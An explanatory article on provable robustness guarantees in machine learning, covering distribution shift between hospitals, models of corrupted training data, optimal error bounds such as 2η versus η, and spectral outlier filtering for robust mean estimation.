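# Provable robustness guarantees for machine learning under distribution shift and corrupted data

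## What a provable robustness guarantee is

In machine learning, a provable robustness guarantee is a theorem that limits how badly a trained model can perform when something specific goes wrong with its data. The two main problems studied are data corruption, where some of the training examples are false because of error or tampering, and distribution shift, where the data the model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. The theorems come from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can infer from examples and how much data and computation they need. Most of the theorems apply to models far simpler than those companies deploy, and they often require strong assumptions.

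### Learning from examples

Stavropoulos's *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift* introduces the problem with an example of two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records and treatment outcomes. Hospital B has only patient records, and its doctors want to use A's data to decide how to treat their own patients.

Each record is a list of numbers, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, called the input and written x. The outcome is the label, written y, which might be +1 for a patient who had to return to hospital within a month and −1 for one who did not. A record with its label is an example, and A's examples form the training set. Learning theory treats A's patients as random draws from a probability distribution D, the training distribution, and B's patients as draws from a test distribution D′. Nobody knows either distribution. A learning algorithm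 receives only the samples and outputs a rule that assigns a label to every possible record. The rule's error under D is the probability that it mislabels a new patient at A. Its error under D′ is the probability that it mislabels a new patient at B, which is what B's doctors care about.

A rule can fit the training set perfectly and still fail on new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a rule that memorizes the training inputs and answers 0 for everything else. In their example, it mislabels half of all new cases. To prevent this, the designer fixes a concept class in advance, which is a set of candidate rules from which the algorithm must choose. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if the training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, every algorithm fails on some task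 that another algorithm could learn.

The standard example of a concept class is the class of halfspaces. A halfspace, written sign(w·x − τ), gives each measurement a weight, adds up the weighted values and predicts +1 if the total reaches a threshold τ. Geometrically, it labels patients by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The simplest way to choose a rule from a class is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

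### The ordinary guarantee

Suppose that A's examples are independent draws from D, that the class H contains finitely many rules, and that one of them labels every patient correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that ERM returns has error under D of at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

where |H| is the number of rules and n the number of training examples. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, state the bound in essentially this form, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take a rule whose error exceeds ε. It labels a random patient correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets through n independent patients without a mistake is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|e^(−εn). Since the true rule makes no mistakes,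 ERM also returns a rule with none. Setting |H|e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

With a million rules, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 patients, the bound is (13.8 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 0.18%. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so going from a million rules to a trillion raises it only to about 0.32%. It can also be applied approximately to halfspaces, although there are infinitely many of them, because a computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits. At 64 bits per weight, a halfspace over 20 measurements is one of at most 2^1344 rules, and the bound for 10,000 patients is about 9.4%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present this as a rough estimate and develop sharper tools for infinite classes.

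The assumption of a perfect rule is rarely plausible in medicine, where two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and guarantees only that the returned rule's error is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. It also needs more data. By the bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. For the same million rules and 10,000 patients, this puts ε at about 6.2 percentage points. The theorem does not limit the best rule's error, so if that rule errs on 20% of patients, the guarantee allows an error of about 26.2%.

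Both versions hold for every distribution D, as long as all the training examples and the future patients are drawn from D.

### How it breaks

The effect of corrupted data is easiest to see in an average. If one of 1,000 laboratory values, all near 0, is changed to 10,000, the mean moves by about 10. A larger false value would move it further, and *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) notes that a single corrupted sample can shift the ordinary mean by any amount. The proof above is vulnerable in a different way, because it relies on the true rule making no mistakes on the training set and on bad rules probably making some. Someone who can rewrite enough of A's records can make both conditions false. Formal models differ in how much an adversary may see and rewrite.

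Distribution shift can happen without an adversary. Suppose the rule errs on 0.18% of A's patients, all of them over 90, and B is a geriatric clinic. The guarantee for A still holds, but it is of no use to B.

Real hospitals differ in ways that are harder to spot. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models at four Boston hospitals belonging to one health system. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged patients who were readmitted with the share of readmitted patients who were flagged. The average F1 fell from 0.661 at the hospital of training to 0.616 at the others. The reason for this small drop from an already poor score is that length of stay was related to readmission differently across hospitals. Each extra day went with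 about 2% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General, but about 1% higher odds at Brigham and Women's and at Faulkner. Reweighting the training patients to resemble those of the target hospital did not help.

The losses vary a good deal. Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, trained a model at each of two Amsterdam hospitals and tested it at the other. The models had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.725, while models trained on pooled data had 0.786 and 0.748 at the same two hospitals. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who suffers the event above a random patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. Losses can be much larger for images. The accuracy of a skin cancer model in *NeuroPlast* fell from 81.7% on images from its Vienna source to 65.2% on images from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it caught fell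 from 45.2% to 18.6%. Hospital B has no outcome data, so it cannot directly tell which of these cases it resembles.

### The parts of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee must state some things that an ordinary guarantee can leave implicit, starting with what may go wrong. For example, it might assume that an adversary rewrites up to 1% of A's records, or that B's patients follow any distribution at all. The theorem does not cover other kinds of problems.

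A guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the shift or corruption leaves intact. A typical assumption is that a single halfspace gives the correct label at both hospitals, though the Boston figures on length of stay are a reason to doubt this in practice. Another is that the uncorrupted inputs follow a well-understood distribution such as the Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Under these assumptions, the guarantee usually puts an upper limit on the error, either in absolute terms or relative to the best rule in the class.

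With δ = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the procedure, given its random sample of patients, produces a rule that satisfies the guarantee. This does not mean that the rule labels 99% of patients correctly.

The amount of data and computing time a method needs depends on the assumptions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives methods for learning halfspaces over d measurements when D is Gaussian and D′ can be anything. If some halfspace is correct at both hospitals, the running time is d raised to a power that grows like log(1/ε). Without that assumption, the power grows roughly like 1/ε². For 20 measurements and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps with the assumption and about 10^130 without it.

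### Theorems, certificates and tests

Some guarantees are theorems about an algorithm, known before any data arrive. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) proves one. The inputs are lists of d yes-or-no features, uniformly distributed before the corruption, and an adversary may replace a fraction η of the examples. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, and its error is at most ε plus an amount polynomial in η. That amount can be much larger than η. If it were the square root of η, for example, 1% corruption would permit 10% error on top of ε. If the real records are far from uniform, the theorem does not apply, and the algorithm's output may not reveal this.

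A certificate is a computed statement about one trained model or one prediction. A common design splits the training records into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If 70 of 100 models vote "will return" and 30 vote "will not", changing one model's vote narrows the gap of 40 by two, so an attacker has to change at least 20 votes. If every record belongs to one fixed part, tampering with 19 records cannot change this prediction, though the prediction may be wrong even without tampering.

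*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues) certifies correctness instead. In the simplest case, the method considers every rule in the class that fits A's data without a mistake. If all of these rules agree about a new patient from any hospital, their shared label must be right, provided that the true rule is in the class and holds for that patient too. If the rules disagree, the method gives no certificate, and a large class can leave many patients without one.

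The remaining form is a test that accepts or rejects. In the definition that Klivans and colleagues introduced, the algorithm takes A's labeled records and B's unlabeled ones, and either rejects or outputs a rule. Two conditions hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that if the algorithm accepts, its rule has error at most ε at B. Completeness means that if B's patients follow the same distribution as A's, the algorithm accepts. Without completeness the definition would be empty, since an algorithm that always rejects never certifies anything false. A rejection is not proof that the model would fail at B; the basic definition allows the algorithm to reject even a harmless difference between the hospitals. (In a related design, PQ learning, the system declines individual patients and not the whole hospital.)

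Acceptance guarantees less when no rule in the class is perfect. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, observes that the standard guarantee then allows up to three times the best rule's error, plus ε, even if the two hospitals are identical. Ignoring ε, the limit is 15% if the best rule errs on 5% of patients, and 60% if it errs on 20%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The paper proposes a stronger definition, from which one can efficiently recover the ordinary agnostic guarantee.

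### Benchmark scores and adversarial examples

A benchmark score is the share of correct answers on a fixed collection of test cases. If A keeps 10,000 random patients out of training and then tests one finished rule on them, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% probability that the measured error is within about 1.6 percentage points of the true error under D. This needs no concept class and works for any model, including neural networks. If B had outcomes for its own patients, it could run the same test and would hardly need a more sophisticated method. But B has no outcomes, and the score from A is evidence only about A's patients.

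In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a score of this kind can mislead. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the training systems than in the other, and ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from, using the image alone, in more than 99.9% of cases. So the pneumonia network could have gotten much of its high score by recognizing the hospital system, which would not help it on X-rays from Indiana.

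Testing a model against attacks has a similar limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a defense that has done well against the attacks tried so far can fail against a stronger one, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative. Researchers sometimes combine testing and certificates in a figure called certified accuracy. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate against a given amount of poisoning (deliberate corruption of its training data). This percentage is measured on one test set, even though each certificate is a proof.

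The word "certificate" is most familiar from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the attacker may move an input anywhere within a distance r, and a certificate proves that the prediction stays the same throughout that range. The model is already trained and only one input changes, so the certificate does not cover false records in A's training set. It also does not cover B, whose patients are different people rather than slightly altered copies of A's.

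A prediction can be wrong and still receive a certificate, because the certificate only guarantees that the prediction stays the same. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a constant function: a model that answers "will not return" for every patient receives a certificate for every patient. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certification and security, adds that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

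## Models of corrupted training data and the error no learner can avoid

A guarantee against corrupted data starts from a model of what the adversary can do. Most models fix a contamination rate η, the fraction of training examples that may be false. They differ in whether the adversary can change inputs as well as labels, and in who decides which examples to corrupt. The main ones, in rough order of the adversary's power, are:

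| Model | What the adversary sees and may change | Case at hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | There is no adversary. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. | A clerk miscodes one outcome in 20 at random. |
| Massart noise | The adversary sees each input and sets its flip probability anywhere from 0 to η, below 1/2. | The clerk miscodes thick files more often than thin ones. |
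| Adversarial label noise | The adversary sees everything and flips the labels of a fraction η of the examples, but cannot touch the inputs. | A manager hides the readmissions of one ward. |
| Huber contamination | The adversary fixes one distribution of false examples in advance. Each training example comes from it with probability η. | An import error mixes in records from another clinic. |
| Malicious noise | Chance gives the adversary each example with probability η. The adversary may replace it with anything. | Malware intercepts a random 5% of uploads and rewrites them. |
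| Bounded contamination (nasty noise) | The adversary sees the whole clean sample, picks a fraction η of it and replaces those examples with anything. | An insider reads the registry and replaces the 5% of records that matter most. |
| Heavy contamination | The adversary sees the whole clean sample and adds examples, possibly more than there were, but removes none. | Strangers upload 2,000 records to a registry that held 1,000. |

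The order is only rough. Huber contamination, for example, allows false inputs, but unlike adversarial label noise, it does not let the adversary target particular patients. Names also vary. *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), uses "Huber contamination" for the model in which the adversary sees the samples and chooses which to replace, and "additive mixture model" for what most authors call Huber contamination.

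These models also cover some mistakes that involve no adversary. Suppose a method assumes that A's inputs are Gaussian, but the true distribution is only close to Gaussian, with no event's probability differing by more than η between the two. The real records can then be treated as Gaussian records with a fraction of about η replaced. Bahng and Zhang use this argument to show that an algorithm that is robust to bounded contamination is also robust to a slightly wrong assumption about the distribution.

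### Which errors more data can fix

Random label noise slows learning but does not limit final accuracy. A rule whose true error is e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. With η = 5%, the correct rule disagrees with 5% of the recorded outcomes, and a rule that errs on 10% of patients disagrees with 14%, so a learner with enough records can easily tell them apart. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under this kind of noise. Under Massart noise, too, each recorded label is more likely to be right than wrong, so the correct rule has the lowest expected disagreement.

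An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do lasting damage. If patients over 80 make up 5% of A's records, the manager can reverse all of their recorded outcomes. Collecting ten times as many records does not help, because the manager can then reverse ten times as many outcomes.

This depends on the budget being a fraction. At η = 1%, the adversary may replace 100 records out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. If the adversary can instead replace only 100 records in total, the corrupted share falls to 0.01% when the hospital collects a million, and the unavoidable error falls with it. A fraction suits a faulty device or a careless clerk, whose mistakes grow with the data. Poisoning certificates usually use a fixed count, which suits an attacker who has to forge each record.

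These models also define error differently from ordinary agnostic learning, which treats the recorded labels as the truth. Here the aim is to predict what the labels would have been without corruption. If a manager hid the readmissions of 5% of patients, a rule that reproduces the manager's records perfectly is wrong about those patients. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that under adversarial label noise ERM has an error of about η when measured against the recorded labels, which is optimal. Its error against the uncorrupted labels can be twice as large.

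### Why ERM can err at twice the contamination rate

Suppose A has 1,000 clean records, some rule in the class labels every patient correctly, and an insider replaces 50 of the records (η = 5%). The correct rule makes at most 50 mistakes on the corrupted set, all on planted records. ERM chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on that set, so its rule also makes at most 50. But these could all be on the 950 surviving clean records if the rule fits every planted one. The rule may also be wrong about the 50 patients whose records the insider removed, since those records were not in the training data. Together, these errors give up to 100 mistakes on the original 1,000 records, or 10%, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. With enough data, the error on new patients is at most 2η + ε.

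Malicious noise does less damage because the adversary cannot choose which records disappear. The 950 remaining records are still a fair sample of A's patients, so a classifier that makes 50 mistakes on them has an estimated error of 50/950, or about 5.3%. In general, the error of ERM is at most η/(1 − η) + ε.

For efficient algorithms, the difference between the two models depends partly on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution D or only for one fixed D. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm handles malicious noise at rate η for every D, another handles bounded contamination at the same rate, with an error that rises from τ to about τ(1 − η) + η. This equivalence fails for a fixed D, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which much of cryptography relies on). Some classes are then efficiently learnable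 under malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them under a bounded contamination rate 1,000 times smaller. The proof builds these classes out of cryptographic tools, so the result is little evidence about halfspaces. The gap also shrinks to a factor of two in the tolerable rate for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs (two identical inputs with opposite labels).

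### No deterministic rule can do better in general

The factor of two is not specific to ERM. Blanc gives a short argument for this, which goes back to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002.

Suppose that 10% of A's patients have exactly the same record, as could happen if a record holds only a few yes-or-no answers. Two rules in the class agree about everyone else, but one predicts that these patients will return and the other that they will not. Out of 1,000 clean records, about 100 are of this kind, and they all have the same label. The adversary flips 50 of those labels. The learner then sees 50 identical records marked "returned" and 50 marked "did not return", whichever rule is correct. A deterministic rule must give all these patients the same answer, so in one of the two cases it is wrong about all of them, which is 10% of A's patients, or 2η. The adversary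 can cause this error by changing only labels, and more data would not reduce it.

A rule that tosses a fair coin for each of these patients gets half of them wrong in either case, so its error is 5%, or η. The rule can also report its probabilities instead of tossing coins. A doctor may find "50% risk of return" more useful than a yes or no, and Blanc makes the same point about weather forecasts.

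With randomized rules, the best possible errors are as follows. The percentages are for η = 5% and leave out ε.

| Corruption | Best deterministic rule | Best randomized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label noise | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | half of that (2.6%) |
| Bounded contamination, clean inputs unknown | 2η (10%) | 3η/2 (7.5%) |
| Bounded contamination, clean inputs known | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |

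These limits are for the worst-case class and distribution, so particular problems can be easier. The algorithm also has to suit the corruption model, because Blanc proves that no single algorithm achieves the best randomized error for both malicious noise and adversarial label noise.

### What a clean sample without labels adds

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the learner knows what A's clean inputs look like. A reference sample, meaning a separate set of untampered patient records without outcomes, is enough for this, so the learner doesn't need a formula for the inputs' distribution.

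A simplified version of Blanc's lower bound shows why this helps. Suppose two types of patient, X and Y, each make up 5% of A's patients, and the rest belong to thousands of rare types. The insider removes all but one of the X records, gives the remaining one a false outcome, and replaces the removed records with Y records that also have false outcomes. Y now makes up 10% of the records, and its outcomes are split evenly. The learner can guess at random for Y, which adds 2.5% to its error. It can't distinguish X from the rare types, and guessing at random for all of them would produce far more error. It therefore follows the one X label and gets every X patient wrong, which adds another 5%. The total error is 7.5%, or 3η/2.

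With a reference sample, the learner can detect that X, which should make up 5% of patients, is almost missing from the training set. It can then toss a coin for X too, which brings the total error down to 5%.

The reference sample has to be trustworthy and may have to be large. Its size depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For halfspaces over 20 measurements, d is 21. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Blanc's bounds require d/ε² labeled records and d/ε⁴ unlabeled ones. For ε = 5%, that is about 8,400 labeled records and 3.4 million unlabeled ones, which would be hard for a single hospital to collect.

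### Charging each rule for the corruption it needs

To reach η + ε in general, the learner needs a way to spread its doubt over many candidate rules. It cannot require a low error relative to all of them, because they contradict one another. Blanc's idea is to charge each candidate for the amount of corruption that must have occurred if that candidate were correct. The learner then looks for a randomized rule h such that, for every candidate c,

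error of h if c is correct ≤ charge(c) + ε

The adversary corrupted only a fraction η of the records, so the correct rule's charge is at most about η. The inequality holds for every rule, including the correct one, so h has an error of at most about η + ε. The learner doesn't need to know which candidate is correct. With the 100 identical records, each rule needs 50 false labels to explain the data, so each has a charge of 5%, and the coin toss satisfies both limits. A rule that disagrees with 400 of the 1,000 records has a charge of at least 40%, so h can differ from it widely.

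Counting false labels is enough when the adversary can only change labels. In that case, the condition on h is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from research on algorithmic fairness. Under bounded contamination, the charge must also reflect records that the adversary added or removed. For a group of patients G, the learner computes

(share of training records that c mislabels or that belong to G) − (share of reference records that belong to G)

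and the charge is the largest value over a suitable collection of groups. Suppose c mislabels 30 of 1,000 training records, all of them for patients under 80, and that patients over 80 make up 13% of the training records but 10% of the reference sample. The charge for c is then at least 3% + 13% − 10% = 6%. In a clean sample labeled by c, the difference would be close to zero, and each replaced record can raise it by at most one in 1,000. So if c is correct, the adversary must have replaced about 60 records or more.

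A single h, built as a mixture of majority votes, can meet all these limits at once, up to ε. To prove this, Blanc first shows that for any weighting of the candidates, their weighted majority vote has an average error no greater than their average charge. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that such a mixture exists.

An example adapted from the same paper shows why the majority votes are necessary. Suppose A has 20 equally busy wards, and each rule in the class predicts that patients from exactly one ward will return. The adversary relabels the patients of the correct ward so that nobody appears to have returned. The prediction "nobody returns" errs on 5% of patients, but it isn't in the class. A rule that names the wrong ward errs on 10%, and choosing among the 20 rules at random gives an average error of 9.5%.

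The coin tosses, however, are often unnecessary. If no exact record is common, the learner can fix the outcome of the toss for each possible record in advance, and the lucky and unlucky choices nearly cancel out. Blanc shows that this adds an error on the order of √(p ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common record. For p equal to one in a million and δ = 0.01, that is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. The 2η limit is therefore mainly a problem for data in which many inputs are identical, which is rare for patient records with 20 precise measurements.

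Blanc's method for reaching η + ε is not computationally efficient, but Klivans and colleagues (2026) have since found efficient versions for halfspaces and many other classes, under assumptions about the clean inputs.

### When most of the data may be false

The limits above say little once η approaches one half. For example, 2η is then close to 100%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, study a model in which the clean records can be a minority. The adversary sees them and adds others, until the whole set is up to Q times as large as the clean part. Let opt_total be the lowest share of mistakes that any rule in the class makes on the whole set, clean and planted records together. The learner must then return a rule with an error on clean patients of at most

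Q · opt_total + ε

Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 records are clean, so that Q = 3, and the best rule makes 60 mistakes on the 3,000. Then opt_total is 2% and the bound is 6%, plus ε, because even if all 60 mistakes are on clean records, the rule is wrong on 6% of those 1,000. The bound holds even if the best rule on the whole set is not the correct one and the adversary planted records to favor it. A hospital can in principle count the mistakes, but it has to assume a value for Q because it cannot count the clean records.

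The bound is close to the best possible. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 records follow some rule f and the other 2,000 follow its opposite. The clean records could be the 1,000 that follow f or 1,000 of those that follow the opposite. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases, and in one of them it errs on at least half of the patients. The best rule makes 1,000 mistakes, so Q · opt_total is 100%. Klivans and colleagues (2025) use this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt_total for any class that contains a rule and its opposite, as halfspaces do. For the class of all possible rules on a finite set of inputs, they prove that no learner can guarantee an error below Q · opt_total itself. However, that proof only shows that an error this large has some positive probability, which can be tiny when there are many possible inputs.

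The 6% in the example can also be tight. If 60 of the clean records are identical, the adversary can add 60 copies with the opposite outcome and make the other 1,940 planted records consistent with the clean ones. A deterministic rule may then be wrong for 6% of patients, and a rule that tosses a coin for patients with the duplicated record may be wrong for 3% on average.

Making the ε in the bound small can also require a great deal of clean data. Klivans and colleagues (2025) show this for monotone rules over d yes-or-no features, where changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn a prediction of "will return" into "will not". Suppose either every patient returns or none does. The adversary adds as many random records as there are clean ones and gives them all the opposite outcome. Unless the sample is exponentially large in d, there is probably no pair of records in which one has every "yes"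 of the other. Some monotone rule then fits all the labels, so opt_total is zero. But half the records have each outcome, so the learner can do no better than guess.

### Returning several answers

List-decodable learning, another approach to data that is mostly corrupted, returns a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Most of this work concerns problems without labels, such as estimating a mean. Bahng and Zhang explain that once the adversary controls half of the sample, no algorithm can reliably estimate the mean of an arbitrary distribution, because the adversary can make the sample an equal mix of two distributions, either of which could be the real one. With a suitable assumption about the clean data, a list whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − η) is enough. If a third of the data is clean, the list needs three candidates, up to a constant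 factor. Even one sample known to be clean can be enough to pick the right candidate.

The guarantee for heavy contamination gives the hospital a single rule it can use immediately, but the guarantee becomes useless when the planted records strongly contradict the clean ones. If 1,000 records follow f and 2,000 follow its opposite, the bound allows an error of 100%. A list containing f and its opposite would include the correct rule, and one trustworthy patient record with its outcome would show which of the two is correct.

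## Learning from corrupted data by filtering outliers

The limits of 2η and η apply even to a learner with unlimited computing time. Most algorithms that come close to these limits in a reasonable time work by finding and removing the most damaging false records. The method is easiest to follow when estimating the mean of corrupted data, a problem without labels.

### Why medians are not enough

Suppose a hospital wants the mean result on each of 100 laboratory tests over 40,000 patients. The results are independent and Gaussian, scaled so that each test has a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An insider replaces 2,000 randomly chosen records (η = 5%) with false ones in which every value is 1. No single false value looks odd, because about 16% of real patients score above 1 on any given test. The sample mean rises by 0.05 on every test, so its distance from the true mean is 0.05 × √100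 = 0.5.

With only one test, the median would be a good defense, since a false value of a million moves it no further than a false value of 1. In this example it moves by 0.066. But if the hospital takes the median of each of the 100 tests separately, each median has this same small error, and together they give an error of 0.066 × √100 = 0.66, which is larger than the ordinary mean's. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that this method's error can grow like η√d, where d is the number of measurements. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all records, can fail in the same way.

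The Tukey median avoids the problem by considering every direction, not only the 100 tests. A direction is a weighted combination of the tests, so it gives each record a single number. The Tukey median is a point that lies near the middle of the data in every direction. For Gaussian data its error is proportional to η, however many tests there are. Computing it is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for all cases probably doesn't exist. An approximate version that checks a fine grid of directions takes time that grows like 2^d, where d is the number of tests, and 2^100 is about 10^30.

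Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that faster approximations lose accuracy as the dimension grows. They quote Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, who complained in 1997 that none of the recently proposed methods looked practical even for a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

Removing the records furthest from the center doesn't work either. A real record in this example typically lies about √100 = 10 units from the true mean, and almost all lie between 8 and 12 units away. The false records lie exactly 10 units away, so their distance doesn't distinguish them from real ones.

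### The spectral filter

The first efficient algorithms with errors that barely depend on the dimension appeared in 2016. The one that has become standard in practice is the spectral filter:

1. Compute the mean of the records and find the direction in which they vary most. (This direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.)
2. Compare the variance in that direction with the largest variance that clean data would show. If it is not much larger, stop and return the mean.
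3. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction, and remove the extreme ones.
4. Go back to step 1 with the remaining records.

In the example, the records vary most in the direction in which all 100 tests rise together, and the false records lie 10 units out along it. The clean records contribute 0.95 × 1 to the variance in this direction, and the gap between the two groups contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, for a total of 5.7. In a clean sample of this size, chance would raise the largest variance to only about 1.1, so the filter moves on to step 3. The mean is at 0.5 along this direction, 9.5 units from the false records. Filtering out records more than 6 units from the mean removes all 2,000 false records and almost certainly no real patients. On the next pass, the largest variance is about 1.1, and the filter returns a mean with an error of about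 0.05, roughly what a clean sample would have given.

A real record is also about 10 units from the mean, but that distance is spread over 100 directions, with about one unit in each, so the false records stand out only after the filter has found the right direction.

The threshold in step 3 is rarely so obvious. For Gaussian data, the algorithm looks for a distance beyond which there are several times as many records as a Gaussian allows. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a distance exists whenever the variance is too large, and that more than two thirds of the records beyond it are false. If the hospital knows only an upper limit on the variance, it has no Gaussian tail to compare with, so the algorithm picks the threshold at random, in a way that makes the chance of removing each of the most extreme records proportional to its squared distance from the mean. On average, this removes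 at least as many false records as real ones. Only ηn of the n records are false, so the filter is unlikely to remove many real patients' records before it stops.

The thresholds in the original proofs were too conservative for practical use. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they had to tune the thresholds empirically.

### What undetected outliers can do

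The insider could try to evade the filter by placing the false records only 2 units out. The largest variance would then be about 1.14, which is hard to distinguish from chance, so the filter might remove nothing, but the mean would move by only 0.1. In general, if a fraction η of false records shifts the mean by δ, those records must lie an average of δ/η from the true mean in the direction of the shift. This adds about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance. With η = 0.05, a shift of 0.5 adds about 5, and a shift of 0.1 adds about 0.2.

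The insider could also scatter the 2,000 false records 10 units out in random directions. No algorithm could reliably tell them from real patients' records, but their effects would nearly cancel out, shifting the mean by only about 0.01. The filter only needs to find groups of false records that shift the mean in the same direction.

Some damage leaves no trace in the variance. The insider could take the 5% of patients with the lowest values in some direction and replace them with average ones. This raises the mean in that direction by about 0.1 and lowers the variance. How much an adversary can achieve this way depends on the tails of the clean distribution, and so do the error bounds:

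| Assumption about the clean data | Error of the mean | Records needed | For η = 5% and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction | O(η√log(1/η)) | about d/η² | error 0.09 with 40,000 records |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | O(σ√η) | about (d/η) log d | error 0.22σ with 9,200 records |

A sub-Gaussian distribution has tails at least as thin as those of a Gaussian. O(·) hides a constant factor. The last column ignores constant factors and some logarithms. Neither error depends on the number of measurements.

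Both errors are the best possible under their assumptions, up to constants. Bahng and Zhang give an example for the second row. Suppose a test gives 0 for 95% of patients and 4.5 for the other 5%, with a mean of about 0.22 and a variance just under 1. If the insider changes the 5% to 0, the data are identical to those from a hospital where everyone scores 0. If the rare value were 4,500, the same change would lower the mean by 1,000 times as much, so no bound is possible without some limit on the variance.

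For exactly Gaussian data, the Tukey median does slightly better, with an error of O(η). Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can match this under bounded contamination. The evidence is a proof about statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. The lost factor of √log(1/η) is small, about 1.7 at η = 5%.

The better bound requires the hospital to know how the clean values vary and correlate. Estimating this from corrupted Gaussian data takes about d²/η² records, or 4 million in the example. The filter also cannot distinguish an attack from a rare group of real patients. If 5% of A's patients were on dialysis and had true values 10 units out, the filter would remove them and its estimate would be off by 0.5.

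### Replacing the rule with a polynomial

Classification is harder because the false records also have labels, and the learner has to find a rule rather than a single point. In an early use of outlier removal for this problem, Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) removed extreme points along the direction of largest variance to learn halfspaces under malicious noise. More recent methods combine a stronger filter with polynomial regression and can handle many other concept classes.

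ERM can be very slow, because finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on a noisy training set is NP-hard in the worst case. In 2008, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed how to avoid this search by fitting a polynomial to the labels. A polynomial of degree ℓ is a weighted sum of terms, each the product of at most ℓ measurements. The method chooses the weights that minimize the average of |y − p(x)| over the training records, and then predicts +1 wherever p(x) exceeds a suitable threshold. Choosing the weights is a convex problem that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of weights, which is at most about d^ℓ.

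The method works if some low-degree polynomial p is close to the correct rule f, which here means that the average squared difference under D, E[(f(x) − p(x))²], is small. A class has low-degree approximation if every rule in it has such a polynomial. Because p only has to be close on average, it can be far off for records that occur very rarely.

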